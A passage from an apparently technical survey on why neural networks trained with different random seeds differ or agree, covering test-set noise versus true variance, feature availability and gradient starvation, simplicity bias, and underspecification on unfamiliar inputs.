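With 10,000 images the correction is negligible. The observed variance is 0.149² = 0.0222 and the predicted variance is 0.145² = 0.0210. The difference is 0.0012, and its square root is about 0.034 points. Jordan's own figure, from less rounded numbers, is 0.033. The subtraction has to use variances, because standard deviations can't be added or subtracted this way.

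| Training length | Observed standard deviation | Predicted from independent errors | Estimated true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.033 |

After 4 epochs, the networks really differed in quality. By 64 epochs, these differences had almost disappeared, and about 95% of the remaining variance came from the limited number of test images. On a test with a million similar images, the spread due to independent errors would shrink to about 0.015 points, while the true spread would stay at 0.033 points.

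Jordan also checked independence directly across the roughly 50 million pairs of test images. He found only five pairs where the chance of getting both right differed by more than two percentage points from what independence predicts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because tiny dependencies add up over so many pairs. An average dependence of about 0.003 percentage points per pair would be enough to produce the large true spread of the 4-epoch networks. The comparison of total variances is more convincing because it includes all these small effects.

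### Why test scores have to vary

Jordan's explanation for the variation on the test set starts from a regularity that Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues described in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021). Many runs of the same recipe are calibrated as a group if the share of runs that choose a label matches how often that label is correct. For example, among images that 30% of the runs call a cat, about 30% are cats.

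With only two classes, the variance can be derived in a few steps. Let q be the share of runs that label an image "cat" rather than "dog".

1. If the runs are calibrated, the image is a cat with probability q.
2. A randomly chosen run is wrong if it votes "cat" on a dog, with probability q(1 − q), or "dog" on a cat, with the same probability. Its chance of error is therefore 2q(1 − q).
3. The share of runs that get the image wrong is either q or 1 − q. In both cases, the image adds q(1 − q) to the sum in the variance formula, which is half the chance of error.
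4. Over n images, the sum is on average n × error/2. Dividing by n² gives error/(2n).

For example, suppose 70% of runs vote "cat" on each of 100 images, of which 70 are cats and 30 are dogs. An average run gets 21 of the cats and 21 of the dogs wrong, or 42 errors in total. Each image adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to the sum, so the sum is 21, half the number of errors.

The full theorem also allows for real differences between runs:

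expected test-set variance = error/(2n) + (1 − 1/n) × true variance

When the true variance is small, only the first term matters. With an error rate of 5% on 10,000 examples, the variance is 0.05/20,000 = 0.0000025, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points. A developer would see this much spread even if every run had the same true accuracy.

Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. The predicted spreads matched the observed ones with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. For more than two classes, he proved only a lower limit of error/(nk), where k is the number of classes. For the 64-epoch networks, this gives a standard deviation of at least 0.075 points, about half of what he observed.

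"Inevitable" therefore applies only to calibrated runs. A linear model trained repeatedly on CIFAR-10 varied by less than 0.01 points, because training always leads to nearly the same solution. Its runs all make the same predictions, even when they are wrong, so they aren't calibrated. Jiang and colleagues showed that deep networks are approximately calibrated in practice but didn't prove why.

They did prove that two calibrated runs disagree, on average, exactly as often as one run is wrong. In their experiments with runs that differed only in starting weights or data order, the error rate was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 networks fit this well, with an error rate of about 10% and a disagreement rate of 10.7%. Zhuang and colleagues' ResNet-50 runs fit less well, because each was wrong on about 23.4% of ImageNet images but two runs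 disagreed on only about 15%. Those runs shared more mistakes than calibrated runs would.

A later paper by Jordan, *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), replicated the main result with a much faster training recipe. In six settings with 10,000 runs each, the standard deviation of accuracy on the test set was between 0.116 and 0.157 points, while the true standard deviation was between 0.018 and 0.037. These runs lasted at most 20 epochs. With the original recipe, the true variance was five times as large after a similar number of epochs, and it became small only in the 64-epoch runs. Jordan concludes that the true variance depends more on how quickly training converges than on how long it lasts.

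The same experiments support the link with calibration. Some settings averaged each network's answers over several shifted and mirrored copies of a test image. This reduced the spread on the test set but made the runs less well calibrated, as the theorem implies.

### What a steady average leaves open

Jordan's result is about average accuracy on inputs like the training data, and it's compatible with frequent disagreement on individual inputs. If a run gets image i wrong with probability eᵢ, the chance that one of two runs gets it right and the other gets it wrong is 2eᵢ(1 − eᵢ). For the 64-epoch networks, the sum of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) is about 210, so two runs differ in this way on about 420 of the 10,000 images. These differences nearly cancel, and the number of images each run gets right typically differs by only about 20.

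Differences between runs can matter to individuals even when overall accuracy is similar. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds that, among medical classifiers with similar accuracy, some patients' predictions depend on which model a clinic happens to use, and therefore on the random seed. A hospital comparing two such models by accuracy would have no reason to prefer either, but a patient could get a different prediction from each.

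Average accuracy can also hide rare failures. Suppose half of all runs learn a bad habit that makes them get one input in 5,000 wrong. Accuracy in those runs falls by 0.02 points, well within the true spread that Jordan measured. His method would correctly show that all runs are about equally accurate, but a developer who cared about that input would not learn about the failure from it.

### When some runs really are better

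Some training settings can produce real differences between runs. Jordan trained 1,000 networks at each of 13 learning rates. A rate of 0.5 gave the best average accuracy and the smallest spread. Doubling that rate raised the standard deviation of test-set accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 percentage points, but the estimated true variance rose fivefold. He conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that doesn't make runs differ much in true accuracy. Removing data augmentation lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%, as did removing 80% of the training images, but the networks without augmentation had 3.5 times as much variance as those trained on fewer images.

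The 2024 paper names two exceptions to its main conclusion, and the first is unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same, using 3,668 training examples. The smaller model behaved much like the image classifiers. Its test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of its underlying accuracy was only 0.21. The 15% of seeds that did best on a separate validation set were only 0.09 points above average on the test set. For the larger model, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all the variation was real. Its test accuracy could differ by more than 15 points between runs. A developer who fine-tuned the larger model several times and kept the best run would get a better model.

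The second exception is test data that differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet, with an average accuracy of 71.0%, and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy on five test sets. It was 0.034 points on the standard set and 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, a newer set that researchers collected to resemble the original. On the three sets that were deliberately different, it was 0.179 for ObjectNet, 0.181 for ImageNet-R and 0.257 for ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. Among 50 runs, one would expect to find two whose true accuracy on drawings differs by more than a point.

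A run's accuracy on one unfamiliar test set was mostly unrelated to its accuracy on another. For example, accuracy on drawings was unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet. The only sizeable correlation (R² = 0.14) was between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which both contain many sketch-like images. Training therefore doesn't seem to make some networks better than others in general. Some runs probably learned features that happen to suit drawings.

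Jordan considers the reason for the extra variance unknown, but his results agree with a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. They analysed a simple linear classifier and found that the starting weights affect its behaviour more on inputs outside the range of the training data. Training does little to correct a weight that never affects the training loss, so the weight can keep part of its random starting value, which affects the output only on unfamiliar inputs.

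These differences are large compared with the spread on familiar images but small in absolute terms. A standard deviation of a quarter of a percentage point in accuracy wouldn't worry most developers. The finding matters mainly because results on the standard test barely reveal these differences.

### Evidence from other kinds of model

Language model pretraining mostly looks steady across runs on average measures. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million weights and found a standard deviation in the loss of about 0.008 across seeds. Varying only the starting weights or only the data order gave nearly the same figure. Each condition had only five runs, so the small differences between conditions mean little, but the pattern matches what Jordan saw in long image training.

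Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 language models with one billion weights, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks where scores varied most across these models were also those where a single model's score varied most between late checkpoints. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, scores from the last 30 checkpoints of one run spanned 1.7 points. This suggests that a gap between two seeds is often no more meaningful than a gap between two nearby checkpoints in one run. The result doesn't rule out lasting differences between runs, because the correlation compares benchmarks with each other and doesn't separate true variance from test-set noise.

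Fine-tuning gives less consistent results. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points on a task about duplicate questions, but 18.22 points on one version of a task about whether one text follows from another. Independent errors could produce a spread that large only on a test with fewer than eight questions, so the runs must have differed in quality. The numbers are consistent with some runs failing to learn the task at all, which would make this another case of Jordan's first exception.

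Results for more recent fine-tuning methods point the same way. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated fine-tuning of a language model with identical data and settings. It estimates the variation between runs at roughly twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. Independent errors alone wouldn't produce that much variation, so if the estimate is right, some of these runs really were better than others.

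Image generators also vary in ways that more testing can't remove. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), researchers trained the same generator with 25 seeds, drew ten sets of images from each, and scored them with FID, a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. Retraining changed the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same model. But the variation from new images was only about 0.4% of the score, so the variation from retraining was a little over 1%.

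The most extreme result is in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026), which used a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input can alter a network's answer. Ten MNIST networks had nearly equal accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But for one size of change, the proof succeeded on an average of 54.3% of inputs, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks. Each network was tested on 100 inputs, so if successes and failures were independent, sampling could account for a standard deviation of at most 5 points.

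Le and Cao also repeated Jordan's split test. On MNIST, the networks' robustness on one half of the inputs correlated almost perfectly with their robustness on the other half, so some seeds really did produce more robust networks. On detecting frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, the correlation ranged from 31% to 83%, and much of the spread in robustness was close to what chance would produce. The contrast with accuracy on MNIST is partly due to the experiment's design, because training stopped once a network reached a fixed test accuracy. This forces the accuracies together and may have given some networks more training than others. Still, networks with equal accuracy clearly weren't always equally robust.

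*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) gives a smaller example of Jordan's second exception, from speech recognition. The seed that produced the fewest word errors on familiar recordings produced the most on Common Voice, a different collection of speech. With only a handful of seeds, this reversal could easily be luck, but anyone who had chosen the model by its score on familiar recordings would still have picked the worst one for the new speakers.

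## The view that data and settings select what a model learns

On the third view, the training data determine which features are useful, and the network's design and hyperparameters determine which of those features are easy to learn. If one feature is clearly more useful and easier to learn than the others, nearly every run should rely on it, whatever the seed.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the correct label in the training data, and availability is how easily a given network can extract and use it. At the mango stall, colour and softness are equally predictive, but colour is far more available while the fruit is behind glass.

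A developer can compute predictivity from the data alone, but availability also depends on the learner. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet rely mostly on texture, whereas people recognise solid objects by shape. Such a classifier might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because both have wrinkled skin. Researchers call an easy feature like texture a "shortcut", and they call the feature that defines the category the "core feature".

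### How one feature starves another

Features compete because the network learns them all from the same errors. Most classifiers train with the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. With two classes, the strength of an example's push on the weights is one minus that probability. A network that favours neither label gives the right one a probability of 0.5, so the push is 0.5. If learning to use colour then raises the network's score for the right label to 5, the probability is 99.3% and the push falls to 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. The example now contributes almost nothing to the gradient, even though it could still have taught the network about softness.

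*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. It analyses a class in which every example has one feature and only some examples also have a second. The network learns the common feature from every example, which soon reduces the loss on all of them, so it learns the rarer feature more slowly than it would if the common one were absent.

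Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define the effect precisely in *Gradient Starvation*. Each feature has a strength, which combines how much it varies in the data with how strongly the network responds to it. One feature starves another if increasing the first one's strength makes the trained network respond less to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified network with two classes and two features of unequal strength, if the features overlap in the examples. The proof assumes an extremely wide network that behaves as a linear function of its weights.

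They also show the effect in an ordinary small network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane. In one version of the data, no straight line could separate the groups, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. In the other, a slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap. The network then relied only on horizontal position, so its boundary passed very close to some points. Training for longer didn't restore the curved boundary, nor did weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation or the Adam optimiser.

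Here a small change in the data, not the seed, altered what the network learned. The outcome can therefore be determined by the data and still be sensitive to small changes.

### The race in numbers

A simple model shows how large an advantage can become. Suppose two features each indicate the right answer on every training example, so either would be enough. The network should output 1. Feature i has availability aᵢ, and the network multiplies it by one weight in the first layer and another in the second. If wᵢ is the product of these two weights, then

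total output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂

loss = ½(1 − total output)²

Assume that the two weights for each feature start equal (the layers are "balanced") and that gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Each weight then grows in proportion to the other weight on the same path, and their product grows as

dw/dt = 2aw(1 − total output)

Because of the factor w, a feature grows faster the larger it already is. The factor in brackets is the remaining error, which both features share. When this error reaches zero, both stop growing, even if one is still small.

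Suppose the availabilities are 1.2 and 1.0, and both products, w₁ and w₂, start at 0.001. The logarithm of w₁ always rises 1.2 times as fast as the logarithm of w₂, so when w₂ has grown by a factor of g, w₁ has grown by a factor of g to the power 1.2.

| Growth of the second product | Output from feature 1 | Output from feature 2 | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0.0012 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
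| 10 times | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.971 |
| 100 times | 0.301 | 0.100 | 0.599 |
| 221 times | 0.779 | 0.221 | 0 |

A 20% advantage in availability thus produces a 78/22 split of the output. If both products start at 0.000001 instead, the second grows by a factor of about 80,000 before the error is gone, so the advantage has longer to compound and the split is 92/8. In a single-layer model the advantage does not compound, because each weight grows at the rate a(1 − total output), whatever its size. The split would be about 59/41 from any very small start.

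When two features are equally available, only their starting weights can make one feature's share larger than the other's. A two-layer network preserves the starting ratio exactly, because both products always grow by the same factor, while a three-layer network enlarges it. Suppose each of the three weights is 0.11 for one feature and 0.10 for the other. The products start at 0.001331 and 0.001, a 57/43 split. Each weight u grows at a rate proportional to u², so the reciprocals 1/u fall at the same speed for both features and the difference between them stays at 10 − 9.09 = 0.91. The error reaches zero when the cubes of the two weights add up to 1, which happens at weights of about 0.95 and 0.51. The cubes are then 0.87 and 0.13, so the split has widened from 57/43 to 87/13. If all the weights start ten times smaller, the split still starts at 57/43 but ends at 99.9/0.1.

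Both the third view and the path-dependent view therefore apply to this model. Availability gives one feature an advantage in every run, while the random starting weights give an advantage that can differ from run to run. Depth and small starting weights can increase both advantages.

This account leaves out a good deal, including that units in real networks serve several features at once and that two features are rarely interchangeable on every example. If the winning feature gives the wrong answer on some examples, those examples keep producing error, and the network can go on learning the losing feature from them.

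### When availability beats predictivity

Hermann and colleagues varied the two properties separately, using artificial data with a shortcut and a core feature. The core feature pointed to the right label in 90% of examples, while the shortcut's rate ranged from just over half to 90%. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal in the 100-number input, in some tests to 64 times the size of the core feature's.

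Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable, since the shortcut carries real information. The researchers therefore compared each network with the best statistical classifier for the same data. They defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the classifier's.

When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. This bias increased with depth when the shortcut was 85% predictive and its signal was 64 times as large as the other feature's. When the features were equally predictive and the signal ratio was 32, networks with nonlinear units were more biased than linear ones. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a clear bias.

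A feature's availability depends on how many steps a network needs to recover it, as well as on its size. In another test, both features had the same size, but the core feature first passed through several random nonlinear layers, so a network had to undo more steps to recover it. The networks relied more on the other feature.

The researchers also derived a rule for very wide networks with one layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If μ measures how far apart a feature places the two classes, relative to the spread within each class, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger

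availability × μ

Suppose one feature has μ = 1, which makes it right 84% of the time, and another has μ = 1.5, which makes it right 93% of the time. The network relies more on the less accurate feature once that feature is more than 1.5 times as available as the other. The derivation uses several approximations, so the rule is better at predicting which feature the network relies on more than at predicting the size of the difference.

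The same theory finds no availability bias in linear networks, whereas the linear model in the race had a strong one, because the two results assume different conditions. In the very wide networks of the theory, the weights barely move from their starting values, so nothing compounds. The theory's measure also can't detect bias in a linear network, because changing availability there only rescales the predictions, and the measure ignores scale. In the experiments, the features were wrong on different examples, so a linear model had a single best way to combine them and could approach it with enough training. The features in the race were interchangeable, so every split that added up to 1 was equally good, and the split the model learned depended on the path training took.

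Much of the difference in availability between features in real images seems to come from how much area they cover. Hermann and colleagues trained an 18-layer classifier on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when the square was more predictive. They also trained networks on Waterbirds, a set of images made by placing cut-out birds on photographs of land or water. The bird indicated the right label in 99% of training images, but as the background became more predictive, networks relied on the background far more than the best statistical classifier would. Networks relied more on the birds when the birds were larger or when the backgrounds were partly masked or grey.

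For the artificial data, the researchers report averages over ten runs. The averages show which way networks lean, but not how often a single run leans the other way.

### Simplicity bias

Networks also tend to learn simple features over complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. Researchers disagree on what "simple" means. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists rival definitions, including the fewest straight pieces in the boundary between classes, the fewest weights needed to learn the feature, and how easily a linear classifier can read the feature from an untrained network. The term "availability" avoids this dispute because it refers only to how easily a network can use the feature.

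Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove an extreme case for data whose features are independent within each class. Suppose the first number in every input is at least 1 for one class and at most −1 for the other, so a single cut-off separates them. The second number is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other, which requires two cut-offs. They show that training leads to a network that uses only the first number. The same holds however many features like the second are added. If an input combined the first number from an example of one class with all the other numbers from an example of the other class, the network would classify it by the first number.

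The proof assumes infinitely many hidden units, infinitely small training steps and training that converges. The starting weights are still random, but a network with infinitely many units starts with every kind of unit, so chance doesn't affect which kinds it has. The proof therefore supports the third view only in an idealised setting. The researchers also found that networks trained on real images, including the Waterbirds dataset, depended on only a few combinations of their inputs.

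The scale of the starting weights affects how training proceeds. In the rich regime, the weights must change a lot, and the hidden units come to detect features of the data. In the lazy regime, tiny changes to very many weights are enough to fit the data, so the hidden units barely change. Morwani and colleagues link these regimes roughly to two standard recipes for starting weights, named after Xavier Glorot and Kaiming He. They present theoretical evidence of simplicity bias in both regimes, although the result for the lazy regime covers a narrower kind of data. The compounding in the race happens in the rich regime, because it requires weights to grow many times over.

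### How the amount of data changes the winner

If networks always chose the simplest feature, they would never learn anything difficult from data with an easy shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, suggest that the choice depends on the amount of data. They imagine someone who has to send a list of labels in as few bits as possible to a person who already has the images. The sender can first describe a rule for predicting the labels and then send only the information that the rule leaves out:

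total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label

where N is the number of examples. A complex rule costs more to describe but saves bits on every label.

Suppose a rule based on colour takes 200 bits to describe and leaves 0.8 bits per label, while a rule based on shape takes 1,400 bits and leaves 0.2. With 1,000 examples, colour costs 1,000 bits in total and shape costs 1,600. With 4,000, colour costs 3,400 and shape 2,200. The switch comes where the extra description has just paid for itself:

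N = (1,400 − 200) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 2,000

The theory predicts that a network will switch from colour to shape at about this point. A harder core feature delays the switch, and a less predictive shortcut makes it happen earlier.

Marty and colleagues estimated the length of a rule by training networks on more and more examples in which only one feature was informative. They added up the extra loss from before the network had fully learned the feature. By this measure, a simple feature is one that a network learns from few examples, so simplicity is close to availability. The theory uses measurements of each feature alone to predict the result when features compete, so it doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape.

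The prediction was tested on coloured handwritten digits, which a small network had to sort into those below 5 and those 5 or above. In one test, colour gave the right answer 75% of the time and shape always did. The network relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on many. Across all the variants of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

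Another test showed that more data can also make a network less robust. Shape now indicated the correct label only 85% of the time, but colour indicated it perfectly within each of two groups of images. A network could tell the groups apart by memorising 100 random patterns, one of which appeared in a column of pixels at the edge of each image. With a moderate amount of data, the network relied on shape, but with more, it memorised the patterns and relied less on shape, although the patterns would be useless on images from other sources.

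The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed gradually. Marty and colleagues suggest that networks near the switching point use a mixture of both features. However, the plotted results are averages over ten runs for small datasets and three for larger ones, and an average could also change gradually if some runs switched completely and others not at all. The averages therefore don't show whether the seed decides the outcome near the switching point.

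More data also requires more training. Paren compared a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, with a simpler fully connected network. The features were parity rules. Each input contains a string of d zeros and ones, and the label depends on whether a fixed set of about half the positions contains an odd or even number of ones. Knowing the values in only some of these positions gives no information about the label. A longer string makes the feature less available, and flipping some of the labels makes it less predictive.

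With 8,000 examples, both networks reliably learned strings of 16. With 80,000, the fully connected network managed 22, but the transformer did worse than before. It had the same 10,000 training steps in each case, and these accuracies for strings of 18 show two separate reasons for failure:

| Training examples | Transformer, training accuracy | Transformer, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
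| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |

The transformer memorised the answers when trained on 2,400 examples and learned nothing in the time available when trained on 80,000. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer reached 100% on both measures with 80,000 examples. So a larger dataset favours a complex feature only if training runs for enough steps, and the number of steps is a hyperparameter.

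Other tests in the study made features compete. With two features of different length and predictivity, both kinds of network used the better one whenever they had at least 80,000 examples, as the compression account would predict. The transformer's training time again grew with the data. Paren then combined five short features, each right 60% of the time, with one that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both networks struggled to use the perfect feature once its string length reached about 10, or 14 when the weak features had strings of length 2. Unlimited new examples helped the fully connected network but often made the transformer worse.

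The transformer did better with noisy labels, and the fully connected network did better with long strings. These differences can't be attributed to design alone, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting and used a different learning rate and more regularisation. The results show that a learner's design and settings can change which feature it learns, but all the networks were small, so the results don't predict which features a large language model will learn.

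### Settings that select the algorithm

Hyperparameters can also determine how a network computes its answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), small transformers learned to add numbers that wrap round after 59 values, as the hours on a clock do after 12. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

Many of the networks placed the numbers on a circle. Some then used the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The angles add up to 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1.

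Other networks used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers. The halfway points of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Both 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 give 1, so their halfway points share a line, although the first is much closer to the centre. The network finds the answer by finding the line nearest the point, as if the circle were a pizza cut into thin slices. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines meet. The networks made up for this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. One trained network scored 32.8% when the researchers left it a single circle, and 91.4% with three.

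The Clock requires multiplying inputs. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position in the input draws on the others. The Pizza requires only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. Zhong and colleagues therefore added a setting that varied the strength of attention from 0, where every position always gets the same weight, to 1, where attention works normally. Networks mostly used the Pizza below a certain value and the Clock above it. The threshold was higher in wider networks, probably because the ordinary layers gain more from extra width than attention does.

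Every network in this comparison had 100% validation accuracy, but it left out most of the networks that solved the task. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used other arrangements, which the researchers mostly left for future work. The two settings separate the Clock from the Pizza well, but that doesn't show that hyperparameters decide everything about the solution. The researchers note that different starting weights can also lead to different algorithms.

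The difference between the algorithms has little practical effect here, because only 3,481 pairs of numbers exist and both algorithms get them right.

The learning rate and batch size may also affect which features a network learns. Morwani and colleagues mention work by Galanti and Poggio that relates these settings to the rank of the trained weight matrices, which is the number of independent directions a layer uses. A network that uses fewer directions has less room for additional features, but this link is less direct than the one between attention and the Clock.

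### Clear advantages and near ties

The third view is strongest when one feature has a large advantage. Pezeshki and colleagues trained networks on digits whose colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images. Shape could predict the label in at most 75%, because the researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images. In the test images, colour usually pointed to the wrong label. Ordinary training gave an average test accuracy of 23.7% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. All the runs must have relied heavily on colour, since guessing would have given an accuracy of 50%.

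The researchers then replaced weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident about colour that it gets no gradient for learning shape. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. This one change to the training loss moved accuracy by about 45 points, compared with about one point for changing the seed. The researchers needed the test images to find the right strength for the penalty, and a developer wouldn't normally have them. Colour was also both more predictive and more available than shape, so the experiment is an easy case for the view.

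A small advantage in availability may not overcome a head start. In another two-layer race, the less available feature starts at 0.0015 and the more available one at 0.001. When the more available feature has an availability of 1.2 and the other 1.0, it overcomes the head start and ends with 70% of the output. When its availability is only 1.02, it ends with 43%. The random draw of the starting weights could produce a head start of this size, so in the second case the winner could change with the seed.

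A near tie is even less stable in a deeper model. Suppose two features are equally available in a three-layer model, with starting weights in each layer of 0.0101 for one and 0.0100 for the other. With this 1% difference per layer, the output is divided 51/49 between the features at the start of training and 88/12 at the end. If a new seed reverses the difference in starting weights, the other feature gets the 88%, though both models fit the training data perfectly.

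Paren's results hint at the same sensitivity in real training. One set of runs used a fixed number of steps, and another used a number scaled to the amount of data. With 8,000 examples, both numbers are 10,000, yet the transformer's average test accuracy on strings of length 18 was 75.7% in one set and 70.5% in the other. Each average covers at least five runs, so individual runs probably varied a lot. Strings of this length were at the limit of what the transformer could learn from that much data. Nearly every run would succeed on much easier strings and fail on much harder ones.

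Near ties may be common in ordinary training data, where many features are redundant. The next section describes experiments in which language models learn grammar from mixed data. They test whether different runs learn different rules when the data support two.

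## Do models with equal test scores behave alike on unfamiliar inputs?

Developers usually test a finished model on a random part of their data that they held back from training. Models that rely on different features can do equally well on this test. The three views lead to different expectations for inputs on which the features disagree. If training is path-dependent, some runs should follow one feature and some the other. If data and settings select the feature, all runs should succeed or fail together. If runs differ only by noise, their scores should stay close together. Jordan found low variance only on familiar inputs, so his result doesn't establish which view is right about unfamiliar ones.

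### Many models that fit equally well

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-back data, even with the network design and training data fixed. They contrast this with a simpler kind of failure, in which every well-trained run should share the same flaw. For example, doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, and a network trained on such photographs may look for the ink because it predicts the diagnosis. An underspecified procedure may be able to return a model without the flaw, but the test score gives no reason to pick that model over the others.

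One of their examples is forecasting an epidemic. The standard model has two unknowns: β, the number of people each patient infects per day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and D, the average number of days a patient stays infectious. Early on, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate

growth rate = β − 1/D

In a simple epidemic model, each patient initially infects β people per day for an average of D days, and early cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. This rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs fit the first weeks of case counts equally well. But a patient infects 3 people in total with the first pair and only 1.4 with the second. The standard equations therefore predict that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 4.5% with the second. When D'Amour's team fitted such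 a model to early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the search started. A more exact count of early cases wouldn't help much, but a medical study of how long patients stay infectious would.

### Damaged photographs

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a full-sized network, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. They tested all 50 networks on copies of the test photographs with heavy artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

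| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The spread on pixelated photographs is more than 20 times the spread on the originals. Independent errors can't explain it, because with 50,000 images and an average of 19.7% they would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. Some seeds therefore produced networks that were more accurate on pixelated images, but there was little or no sign of which ones in the standard test results. Across the 50 runs, the correlations between standard accuracy and accuracy on damaged images were too weak to distinguish from zero. The correlations between accuracy on one kind of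 damage and accuracy on another were also too weak, much as Jordan found for different unfamiliar test sets.

All 50 networks were bad at pixelated photographs, and even a run two standard deviations above the average would still get three quarters of them wrong. Their shared data and design lowered accuracy by more than 50 points, whereas the seed changed it by a few points either way.

### One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

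The differences were much larger in a language experiment. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples. On held-back examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples on average.

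The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a test set designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that one sentence follows from another if the other contains all its words. This works well enough on ordinary examples, but it fails when the subject and object swap places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

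The range depended on the type of sentence. In the first three rows of this table, the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer. It does follow in the last row.

| Example | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
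| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists → The tourists supported the authors | 99% | 100% | 100% |

On misleading passives, nearly every run followed the shortcut, so the outcome didn't depend on the seed. No run mastered the difference between subject and object either, since guessing would have scored 50%. The seed mattered for sentences where the shortcut's influence was strong but not overwhelming.

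The test may also magnify small differences between models. Its sentences follow templates, so all the pairs with subject and object swapped are close to being one question in many wordings. A model that slightly favours "follows" on one pair will probably favour it on most of them, and the opposite preference, even if slight, would reverse most of its answers. The models therefore may not work in deeply different ways, even though their scores range from 0% to 66%. But anyone who tested only one run could have reached the wrong conclusion about what BERT learns from this data.

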